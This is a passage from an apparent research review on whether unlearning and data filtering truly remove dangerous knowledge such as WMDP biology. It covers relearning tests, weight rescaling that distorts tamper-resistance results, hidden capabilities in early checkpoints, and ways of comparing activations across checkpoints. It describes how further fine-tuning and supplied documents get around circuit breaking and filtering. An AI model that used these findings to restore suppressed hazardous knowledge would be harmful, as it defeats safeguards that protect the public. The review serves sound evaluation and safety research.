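For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88%. A model that guesses on four-option questions would have a recovery rate of 36% if the original scored 70%, which is far below 88%. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery, even when it badly damaged the model's other abilities. However, the test does not always produce recovery. When a model was taught invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then put through unlearning, training it on some of the birthdays did not bring back the others.

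In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) left the whole forget set out of the relearning data. They used image classifiers small enough to make training a retrained reference practical. Each classifier sorted 50,000 pictures into ten classes, and the main forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Ordinary pictures would not have worked, because a classifier can recognise an ordinary aeroplane in a picture it has never seen. The retrained reference classified just under 50% of the unusual pictures correctly.

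Several unlearning methods lowered the original classifier's accuracy on the forget set to about the same level, so judged by accuracy alone, they had worked. The researchers then briefly trained each classifier on only the retain set. For three of the methods, including circuit breaking, accuracy on the forget set rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained reference's accuracy did not change. Since the retain set contained none of the 500 forget-set pictures, the unlearned classifiers must have kept what they had learned from them. The effect was weaker when the researchers used new pictures instead of the retain set, so the original training data seems to be especially effective at restoring earlier learning.

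Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could predict this recovery from how far unlearning had moved the weights. They measured the straight-line distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. The methods with the fullest recovery had moved the weights least. The team also tested the classifiers that lie on the line between the two sets of weights:

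θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θᵤ, for α from 0 to 1

Accuracy collapsed partway along the line between the original classifier and the retrained reference, but not for the most vulnerable methods. Plausibly, these methods had moved the classifier only a short way from its original weights, with nothing in between to stop ordinary training from moving it back.

The researchers used this finding to design more resistant methods. One adds random noise to all the weights and then repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods but lost some accuracy on new pictures. A third method created a collapse along the line without moving the weights very far. It was less resistant, so distance predicted resistance better than the collapse did. These results come from small image classifiers,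 which differed from language models in at least one respect. Rounding the weights to lower precision can bring back unlearned knowledge in language models, but it did not do so here.

### Filtered models as a standard for real ignorance

For a large language model and a broad topic, the best available substitute for a retrained reference is a model trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues have tested theirs more thoroughly than anyone else.

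Their filter had two stages. First, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics, and kept 6,178 of the terms as a blocklist. Documents containing at least two of these terms then went to a classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents to judge whether a text was about the topic. In a test that included web text, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of those it flagged were relevant. Using the blocklist alone therefore discards a lot of harmless text. Adding the classifier keeps some of that text but may let relevant documents through. The two stages together added less than 1% to the training computation.

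The team applied the two versions of the filter to pretraining and annealing in every combination. They measured general knowledge as the average score on four standard benchmarks.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, separate rating | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
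| Blocklist | Both stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

Every filtered model was close to chance when it rated answers separately, and none lost much general knowledge. The differences among the four are too small to show which combination is best. No model had a filter at only one stage, so the table cannot show what each stage contributed.

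For the relearning test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on two passes through the 24,453 papers that accompany the WMDP biology questions, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model, while the circuit-broken model soon matched it. The test was demanding, because scores rose less over the same number of tokens when the team instead used 80,000 of the documents that the filter had removed.

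Training on encyclopedia text unrelated to dangerous biology quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the WMDP questions. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same contrast between unlearned classifiers and the retrained reference. The filtered models' lack of improvement is better evidence of ignorance than the slow relearning from biology papers, because encyclopedia text could revive hidden knowledge but could hardly teach the answers.

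Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The team generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it, so someone with the right documents could still get help from them. Circuit breaking prevented this. Every safeguard, including filtering and circuit breaking combined, failed when the models were trained further and then given the abstracts with the questions.

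The failure is still useful for diagnosis. A competent model that only lacks a fact should be able to use it when someone supplies it. If a model can't, but reads other passages well, something is probably interfering with its response to the topic. The interference is not evidence that the model knows the fact, because the team could apply circuit breaking to a filtered model as well.

O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant to further training, but they do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data. They note that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to train for 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Suitable data may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

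Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford classified each token and replaced the medical ones with a placeholder, so that a mostly harmless document could stay in the training data. Their 1.8-billion-weight model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. RMU is an unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on unwanted text towards a random direction. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much further training as an RMU-treated model to match the unfiltered model's performance on medical text.

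### Slow relearning can have other causes

In these experiments, the filtered models relearned more slowly than the unlearned ones. Two papers from late 2026 show why slow relearning does not prove that a model lacked the knowledge.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) made relearning slower than filtering does by giving the model more contact with the unwanted text. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the pretraining data, then followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They later trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest models, with about a billion weights, needed the following amounts of text.

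| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The model that relearned most slowly had therefore trained repeatedly on medical documents, although in reverse. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other ways of suppressing the topic, including training the model to imitate one of its own early checkpoints, but none balanced slow relearning and general performance as well.

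How poorly a model performed before the test did not predict how long relearning would take. Two versions of the smallest model differed only in how the optimizer maintained its state. Compared with an unfiltered model, the error on medical text was 0.47 higher in one version and 10.99 higher in the other. Despite this gap, the two needed nearly the same amount of relearning, 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as a model trained with filtering alone.

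Every model in the study recovered, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the pretraining data. That is far less text than O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood, but the two teams measured different things. Predicting medical papers depends partly on their vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while answering the WMDP questions requires particular facts.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove the converse, that a model with no information about a task can still learn it very quickly. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict another. The proof works because different weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to training.

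A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates how to tell missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. Suppose its output is *a* × *b* and the right answer is 1. If *a* = 0, the output is 0 whether *b* is 1 or 10, and neither version gives any clue to the answer. Now train each version for one step on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.01. The step raises *a* by 0.01 × *b*, to 0.01 in the first version and 0.1 in the second, and leaves *b* unchanged. The first version now outputs 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the second outputs 0.1 × 10 = 1, the right answer.

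Any guarantee of slow relearning that is based only on information has to hold for every equivalent version of the model, including the one that relearns fastest. Rosati and colleagues construct a case in which that version needs only one step, so information alone cannot guarantee that relearning will take longer.

They also show that the order of training can hide information without removing it. Their example is a model with one weight, which starts at 0. One training example has a secret label of +1 or −1, and all the others have the label 0. If each step moves the weight a tenth of the way to the current label, the secret example moves it to +0.1 or −0.1. After 50 more steps on the other examples, the weight has shrunk to about ±0.0005. The output is practically zero, but the sign of the weight still reveals the secret label.

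By their formula, training this model on the secret example again takes 19 steps to bring the loss below 0.01 at the same learning rate, the same number as for a model that had never trained on the example. Relearning speed therefore cannot distinguish a model that contains the secret from one that never learned it.

Rosati and colleagues then repeated a relearning test on the Deep Ignorance models. Before some runs, they rescaled part of the weights without changing the model's outputs. The table gives the average accuracy after 293 training steps, on the WMDP biology questions used for training and on questions held back.

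| Model | Trained questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the trained questions and more than half of it on the held-back ones. It also made the unfiltered model perform about as poorly on the held-back questions as the filtered model had. The researchers conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artefact of how the weights were scaled.

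The results don't fully support that conclusion. Each model had only three runs, with standard deviations of roughly 2 to 8 points, and 293 steps is a small fraction of 10,000. The closest match is between a sped-up filtered model and an unfiltered model that was not sped up. The results show that a relearning test with fixed settings can rank models wrongly, but they don't suggest that the filtered model knew the biology all along. Rescaling does not affect that model's chance-level scores before any further training.

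Rescaling also weakens the case for using weight distance as a general test. It can move the weights far from the original model without changing any output, so a large distance does not prove that any knowledge has been removed.

Ignorance depends only on what a model's weights contain, while resistance to relearning also depends on how someone trains the model next. The same model can relearn quickly with one learning rate and slowly with another. A model never trained on virology may still learn it quickly if it knows a lot of cell biology. An untrained network is also ignorant of virology, but it would take very long to learn it because it would have to learn language first.

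Relearning tests remain the most revealing of the four. If independent facts return after training that did not include them, the model had kept them. If they do not return, the model may still have kept them, so the evaluator can try other learning rates and rescalings, continue until the scores level off, and use the highest score. Repeating the procedure on a filtered model then shows how much of that score a model can reach without the knowledge.

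## Do earlier checkpoints lack a capability or only fail to express it?

An early checkpoint has not been trained to refuse or put through unlearning, so deliberate suppression cannot explain why it fails a test. But it may still have abilities that it does not show. In several experiments, models acquired a skill or a fact well before ordinary prompts could elicit it. A checkpoint from that interval would make a poor baseline for ignorance, because it already has the skill or fact that it appears to lack.

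### Steering can work before prompting does

The clearest case comes from small image generators that Park, Okawa and colleagues trained for *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024). The training pictures each showed a single circle, and the prompts were numbers for colour and size. The pictures included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a generator had to learn to change colour and size independently. A separate classifier judged the generated pictures.

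When asked for a small blue circle early in training, the generators produced something close to a combination they had been trained on. The researchers then tried two other ways to elicit the requested image. They either added the component for a concept, such as blue, directly to the model's internal representation, or exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance by raising blue from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green from 0.4 to 0.3.

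From about step 6,000, both methods produced small blue circles in all five training runs. Ordinary prompts worked only from about step 8,000, and only in some runs. No method worked before step 6,000, so the steering did not supply the ability by itself. When the researchers inserted the part of the finished model that processes prompts into earlier checkpoints, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same point as steering. Later training had therefore mainly taught the model to connect the prompt to an ability it already had.

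In a test with photographs of faces, the training data included no women wearing hats. Steering the activations began to produce them at around 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed to do so after two million steps.

These experiments used only a few simple attributes, and the missing pictures combined parts that the generators had already learned to draw. A fact about a pathogen may not be a combination of things a model has already learned, so the results apply more directly to skills than to facts.

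### Fine-tuning brings abilities forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a similar gap in language models. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights and four tests, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On each test, weak models scored near chance, and scores began to rise only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The team described this as

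score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where *L* is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, *B* is the score of a model without the ability, and *A* is the rate of improvement. *E* is the loss at which improvement starts, known as the point of emergence. Fine-tuning a checkpoint on examples of the task raised *E*, so weaker models could do the task. More examples raised it further, according to the formula

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

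where *D* is the number of examples and *k*, α and *C* are fitted constants. By extending this curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, the researchers could predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They fitted it only to checkpoints of the smallest model, which all scored near chance without fine-tuning, and checked the predictions on the two larger ones. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true point. The method worked up to 4.3 times ahead in training computation on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice ahead on the other two tests.

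A checkpoint that scores at chance can score measurably higher after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that is already there or speeds up its formation. The answer may differ between tests. On MMLU, they fine-tuned on one set of questions and tested on another, so the training could have supplied few of the answers directly. On GSM8K, the examples show how to solve the problems, so a model could learn the method from them.

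The team also tried harder programming problems, of which even the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability to solve them would appear in models with about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Checking this would require training a model of that size on the same data.

More recent work, such as Howe's on copying, forecasts a capability from earlier in the same training run, without fine-tuning. Across 80 small networks, the forecast typically came 84% of the way to the point where copying appeared.

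### A model can store a fact that questions do not reach

For facts, the gap can last however long training continues. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had seen only in pretraining.

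With one biography per person, the models memorised the text, predicting the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Varying the text made a large difference.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, always in the same sentence order | 9.7% |
| Five in different words, same sentence order | 41% |
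| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's activations to predict each detail at different points in a biography. In a model that had seen one version of each biography, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding text rather than to the person. In a model trained on five varied versions, a probe could identify all six details almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them. Results for the birth date, which came first after the name in the fixed order, support this explanation, since models trained on a single version still answered 33% of questions about it correctly.

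A larger model and 1,350 passes over the data did not solve the problem, but including questions and answers in pretraining raised accuracy on the remaining people to 86.6%.

This seriously limits relearning tests that train a model on some facts and test it on others, as Deeb and Roger's does. A model that had memorised 100,000 biographies in a single wording would do badly on such a test, even though it could continue each biography correctly from its opening words. An evaluator with access to the training data should therefore also prompt the checkpoint with the beginnings of passages it was trained on and check whether it completes them.

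An early checkpoint may well store facts it cannot yet express, because it has seen few wordings of each one. Later training could then make a fact available by presenting it in new words, or possibly without mentioning it at all. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people made it much easier to extract facts about others who had only one biography each. But they mixed both kinds of biography together in training, so the experiment does not show that varied text has the same effect when it arrives later.

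### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers often make one by taking a base model, which has only been pretrained, and applying reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The base model is then an earlier checkpoint of the reasoning model, and it scores much lower when each gets one attempt per problem. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

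Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave both models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of doing so at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 99.4%. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

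Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. On another, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

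Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, since most mathematics tests check only the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Luck may matter more on harder tests. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that a model given many attempts can reach the correct answer by accident when few answers are possible. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once.

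Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, obtained similar curves on 120 AIME problems with newer models.

| Attempts | Base, 4 billion weights | After reinforcement learning | Base, 8 billion weights | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

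The smaller base model also gave more varied final answers than the trained one, with 9.4 different answers against 8.0 in 16 attempts. This gave it more chances to be right by accident, which may partly explain how it caught up.

Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of unexpressed ability. When they made the smaller base model start every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, its single-attempt score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. Adding this one word, which contains no mathematics, recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. They then had the base model write each solution, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

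However, those tokens came from the trained model and could carry something it had learned. Simply imitating that model's style did not work. It often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points lowered the base model's score to 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not show that reinforcement learning creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

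Two other recent experiments also suggest that earlier checkpoints often have a capability but fail to express it reliably. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. Longer training did improve reasoning modestly, but better formatting had a much larger effect.

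### The case for new abilities

There is a mechanical reason why reinforcement learning might struggle to add abilities. A common method samples a group of answers to each problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. It gives answer *i* the weight

(rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation + ε)

where *rᵢ* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every answer is wrong, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, presents a stronger version of the argument, that such methods cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But a model can still learn from easier problems in the same training set, and what it learns there may help with harder ones.

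Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around the obstacle by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that later training can extend a model's abilities, but the new abilities may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

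*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, reports that reinforcement learning without a teacher led models to strategies that were absent from the base model, given long enough training and periodic resets. The strength of this evidence depends on how "absent" is measured. A model that fails 256 attempts in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

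Testing the base model with fewer attempts makes new abilities seem more common than they are. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes all eight of its attempts and gets every one wrong. Requiring finished attempts sensibly excludes cases in which the base model ran out of space before answering. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, so an ability it already had could be counted as new.

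On balance, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has mostly made existing abilities more reliable, at least in open models of up to 32 billion weights. It does not settle whether this holds for much longer training, or for models that learn by acting in an environment over many steps. For an ignorance baseline, it matters more that a single attempt can miss many of the problems a model is able to solve. The smaller base model in the table solved 10% of the problems on the first attempt and more than 60% within 256 attempts.

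The dispute is mainly about reasoning, but knowledge tests have the same problem. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, 2026) compared nearly 30 models' answers to each question before and after later training. They found many new correct answers in mathematics and logic after reasoning training, but caution that such gains often reflect better elicitation of existing abilities. Losses were concentrated in questions about culture and general knowledge, so an earlier checkpoint may know some facts that the finished model gets wrong.

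They also correct for luck. If a model guesses whenever it does not know, the share of questions that change from wrong to right by chance is

(1 − a) × (1 − b) / (m − 1)

where *a* and *b* are its accuracy before and after, and *m* is the number of options. For a model that improves from 40% to 50% on four-option questions, this is 10%. One question in ten would therefore appear newly learned even though the model guessed both times.

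One correct answer in several attempts is weak evidence that a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. A model that guesses at random among WMDP's four options will be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. An evaluator can instead ask each question many times and check whether the model picks the right option more often than the others.

### Some abilities really are missing

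A low score can also mean that a checkpoint lacks the capability. Allen-Zhu and Li chose each birth date at random from 67,200 possibilities, independently of everything else. A clean checkpoint, saved before the model saw a person's biography, therefore has no information about the date, and no prompt or change to its activations can reveal it. Dangerous knowledge is often less arbitrary, so a model may be able to infer some properties of a pathogen from what it has learned about similar ones.

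A model can lack a skill because it has not yet formed the components the skill needs. OLMo 2, for example, at one point had a previous-token head but could not yet copy. Howe also trained single-layer networks, which cannot perform the two-step process behind copying, and none learned to copy. Steering cannot activate a component that does not exist, but further training may build it, perhaps quickly if the model already has the parts it depends on.

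A checkpoint can therefore lack an ability but need only a little more training to gain it. Snell and colleagues' method does not distinguish this from a hidden ability, since the ability appears after fine-tuning in either case. The distinction may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, because anyone could then do the fine-tuning. It does matter when the checkpoint is a reference for unlearning, because a finished model trained to imitate the checkpoint's activations may keep any unwanted knowledge they already contain.

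### Some checkpoints learn everything faster

Fast learning in a relearning test may be evidence that a checkpoint has hidden knowledge, because a model should recover such knowledge faster than it learns something new. But networks also differ in plasticity, meaning how readily they change when trained, so a checkpoint that learns toxicology quickly may be one that learns everything quickly.

Snell and colleagues found that, given the same fine-tuning examples, checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss improved more, and the weakest barely improved. Better general abilities could explain this without any hidden knowledge of the task. Very long training may instead reduce the improvement, by leaving weights that are hard to change without harming other abilities. The scale of the weights also matters. By rescaling the weights of the Deep Ignorance models, Rosati and colleagues changed how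 fast the models relearned without changing their outputs.

Two checkpoints that have seen equal amounts of text on a topic may still relearn it at different speeds because one saw it more recently. In a separate experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on the same amount of target data at different points in a stream of other text, then measured how long the model took to recover the target task. Recovery tended to be faster when the target data had come later in the stream.

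### An experiment to separate the explanations

A matched experiment could separate hidden knowledge from plasticity. It would compare an early checkpoint of an ordinary model with a checkpoint of a filtered model after the same number of tokens. The two models should share an architecture, a learning-rate schedule and, as far as possible, the rest of their data. The researcher would give both checkpoints the same further training on some facts about the dangerous topic, then test them on other facts about it. The researcher would then repeat the procedure on fresh copies of both checkpoints, using an unrelated topic that the filter did not touch as a control.

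Let *G* be the improvement on the held-back questions. The quantity of interest is

H = (G for early checkpoint, topic − G for filtered model, topic) − (G for early checkpoint, control − G for filtered model, control)

The first difference measures how much better the ordinary checkpoint learns the dangerous topic. The second removes any general advantage in learning. The hypothetical results below, in percentage points, use toxicology as the dangerous topic and astronomy as the control.

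| Early checkpoint, toxicology | Filtered model, toxicology | Early checkpoint, astronomy | Filtered model, astronomy | H | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 | The early checkpoint had unexpressed knowledge |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 | The early checkpoint learns everything faster |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | The test found no unexpressed knowledge |

The researcher needs the control topic to tell the first two cases apart, and the filtered model to tell whether the early checkpoint had a head start in toxicology or whether toxicology is just easier to learn.

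The experiment would need many questions and repeated runs. With 868 questions per topic and scores around 30%, the standard error of *H* would be about 4.4 points if the errors in the eight scores it combines are independent, so an *H* of 5 points would be weak evidence. Asking every model the same questions should reduce the error, and recording the probability each model assigns to the right answer would reveal smaller changes than counting correct choices.

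Filters for dangerous biology also remove harmless biology, so even a clear positive result might only mean that the ordinary checkpoint learns toxicology faster because it was trained on more text about cells. A second control topic from harmless biology would help show whether this is the cause. A result near zero would not rule out that the checkpoint has memorised text it cannot use to answer questions, so the researcher should also test passage completion.

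The Deep Ignorance suite has most of the models and checkpoints needed for this experiment. O'Brien and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues have already run part of the experiment with relearning tests on dangerous knowledge. Both teams compared fully trained models, so the full experiment would add early checkpoints and the same training on a control topic.

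## How stable are a model's internal representations between checkpoints?

Training adds knowledge to a model, but it also changes how the model encodes its existing knowledge. Suppose one of a layer's activations is high for French text at an early checkpoint, and a different one is high at a later checkpoint. Both checkpoints can recognise French, but comparing their activations number by number would suggest that the later one had lost this ability.

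Using an old checkpoint's activations as a target for the finished model, or adding a weight change learned at one checkpoint to another, assumes that the two models encode things in comparable ways. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that they may not, and that a probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at another. EleutherAI's unlearning method therefore fits a map between the two models' activations before comparing them.

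### Three ways to compare activations

All three common measures start from the same data. A researcher runs the same *N* tokens through both checkpoints and records the activations of one layer. This gives two matrices, *A* for the early checkpoint and *B* for the later one, with a row for each token and a column for each activation. The researcher then subtracts each column's mean.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to its main directions, usually enough to keep 99% of the variance. Call the results *A′* and *B′*. It then looks for a direction *w* in the first and a direction *v* in the second whose values rise and fall together as closely as possible across the tokens:

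ρ = ⟨A′w, B′v⟩ / (‖A′w‖ × ‖B′v‖)

The method first finds the best-correlated pair, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations and ranges from 0 to 1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether tokens that are close together at one checkpoint are also close together at the other. Its simplest version is

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

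where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This score also runs from 0 to 1.

The third approach is to predict the later activations from the early ones. An affine map multiplies each early activation vector *aᵢ* by a matrix *W* and adds a constant vector *c*. Least squares chooses *W* and *c* to minimise the total squared error

Σ ‖W aᵢ + c − bᵢ‖²

The explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the total variance of the later activations. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that always predicts the average scores 0.

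Unlike the other two measures, an affine map's error depends on which model is mapped to which. If a finished model keeps every distinction the early checkpoint made and adds new ones, a map from the finished model to the early checkpoint may be nearly perfect, while the reverse map has a large error.

Fitting the map also requires plenty of text. For a layer with 4,096 activations, each predicted value depends on 4,097 fitted numbers. With fewer tokens than that, least squares can usually fit the data perfectly even if the two models have nothing in common, so the researcher has to test the map on text not used to fit it.

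### How a rotation hides identical information

A hypothetical layer has only two activations. At the early checkpoint, the first is 2 for French text and −2 for English, and the second is 1 for a question and −1 for a statement. Later training rotates the activation vectors by a quarter turn.

| Text | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| French question | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| French statement | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
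| English question | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| English statement | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

Each text's early and later activation vectors are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero. A probe trained to recognise French from a positive first activation would classify only two of the four texts correctly at the later checkpoint. Using the early activations unchanged to predict the later ones gives an explained variance of −1, which is worse than always predicting their average.

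Yet the two activations still carry the same information. The second now indicates the language, and the first indicates whether the text is a question, with its sign reversed. Least squares finds the map (x, y) → (−y, x), and applying it raises the explained variance to 1. SVCCA and CKA also give 1.

The measures give different results when training also stretches the activations. If the value for questions and statements became four times larger, SVCCA would still give 1, and an affine map would still fit perfectly. CKA would fall to 0.47, because questions and statements would be much further apart than French and English. A low CKA score can therefore reflect a change in the relative scale of features without any loss of information.

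*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared activations in a 70-million-weight Pythia model at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A reconstruction trained and tested on the same checkpoint explained 91% of the variance. Applying the early checkpoint's reconstruction unchanged to the late one gave −86%, and fitting a rotation raised this to 73%. Much of the apparent difference was therefore a change of coordinates. A rotation cannot correct for stretching, so the remaining 18-point gap does not show that the early checkpoint lacked information.

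### Early evidence from a small language model

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) followed a language model as it trained for 50 passes over 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. The model was a small recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Saphra and Lopez also trained separate networks, each to predict one property of the next word, such as its part of speech or the topic of the article it came from. After every pass, they used SVCCA to measure how closely the language model's activations resembled those of each network.

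The resemblance was strongest for part of speech, which the model learned early, and it learned topic last. At first, the language model resembled the topic network less than it resembled a network trained on randomly shuffled topic labels, but its resemblance to the topic network grew as training continued. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the model only gradually learned to carry information across long distances in the text.

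Two language models trained on the same data from different starting weights reached a peak SVCCA similarity of about 0.64, even though they had the same design and task. An SVCCA score of 0.6 between two models therefore doesn't mean that one lacks 40% of what the other knows.

By contrast, probe accuracy stayed fairly flat throughout training, even while the language model's predictions improved and its activations changed. Training a new probe at each checkpoint can show that some information is still available, but not that the model now encodes it differently.

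Different layers also settle at different times. *SVCCA*, the paper that introduced the method, found that the layers nearest the input reach their final form first. Saphra and Lopez did not see this in their two-layer model, but *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) did in three larger Pythia models, where the first two layers settled during the last third of training and the other layers never settled.

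A layer may not be comparable with the same layer at another checkpoint. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used CKA to compare the layers within a single model. Nearly all the layers were alike early in training but later separated into distinct groups, so a middle layer of the finished model may have a role that no layer had at the early checkpoint.

### Following individual features

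An overall similarity score does not show which pieces of knowledge changed, so researchers track features, which are directions in a layer's activations that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. They usually find these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of features and represents each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, they must then match the features across dictionaries, because the entries are not linked.

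*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses one fixed dictionary for every checkpoint and records how much each feature's average activation changes. This works as long as the features' directions stay the same. If a feature's direction rotates, the feature will seem to weaken even though the model still uses it.

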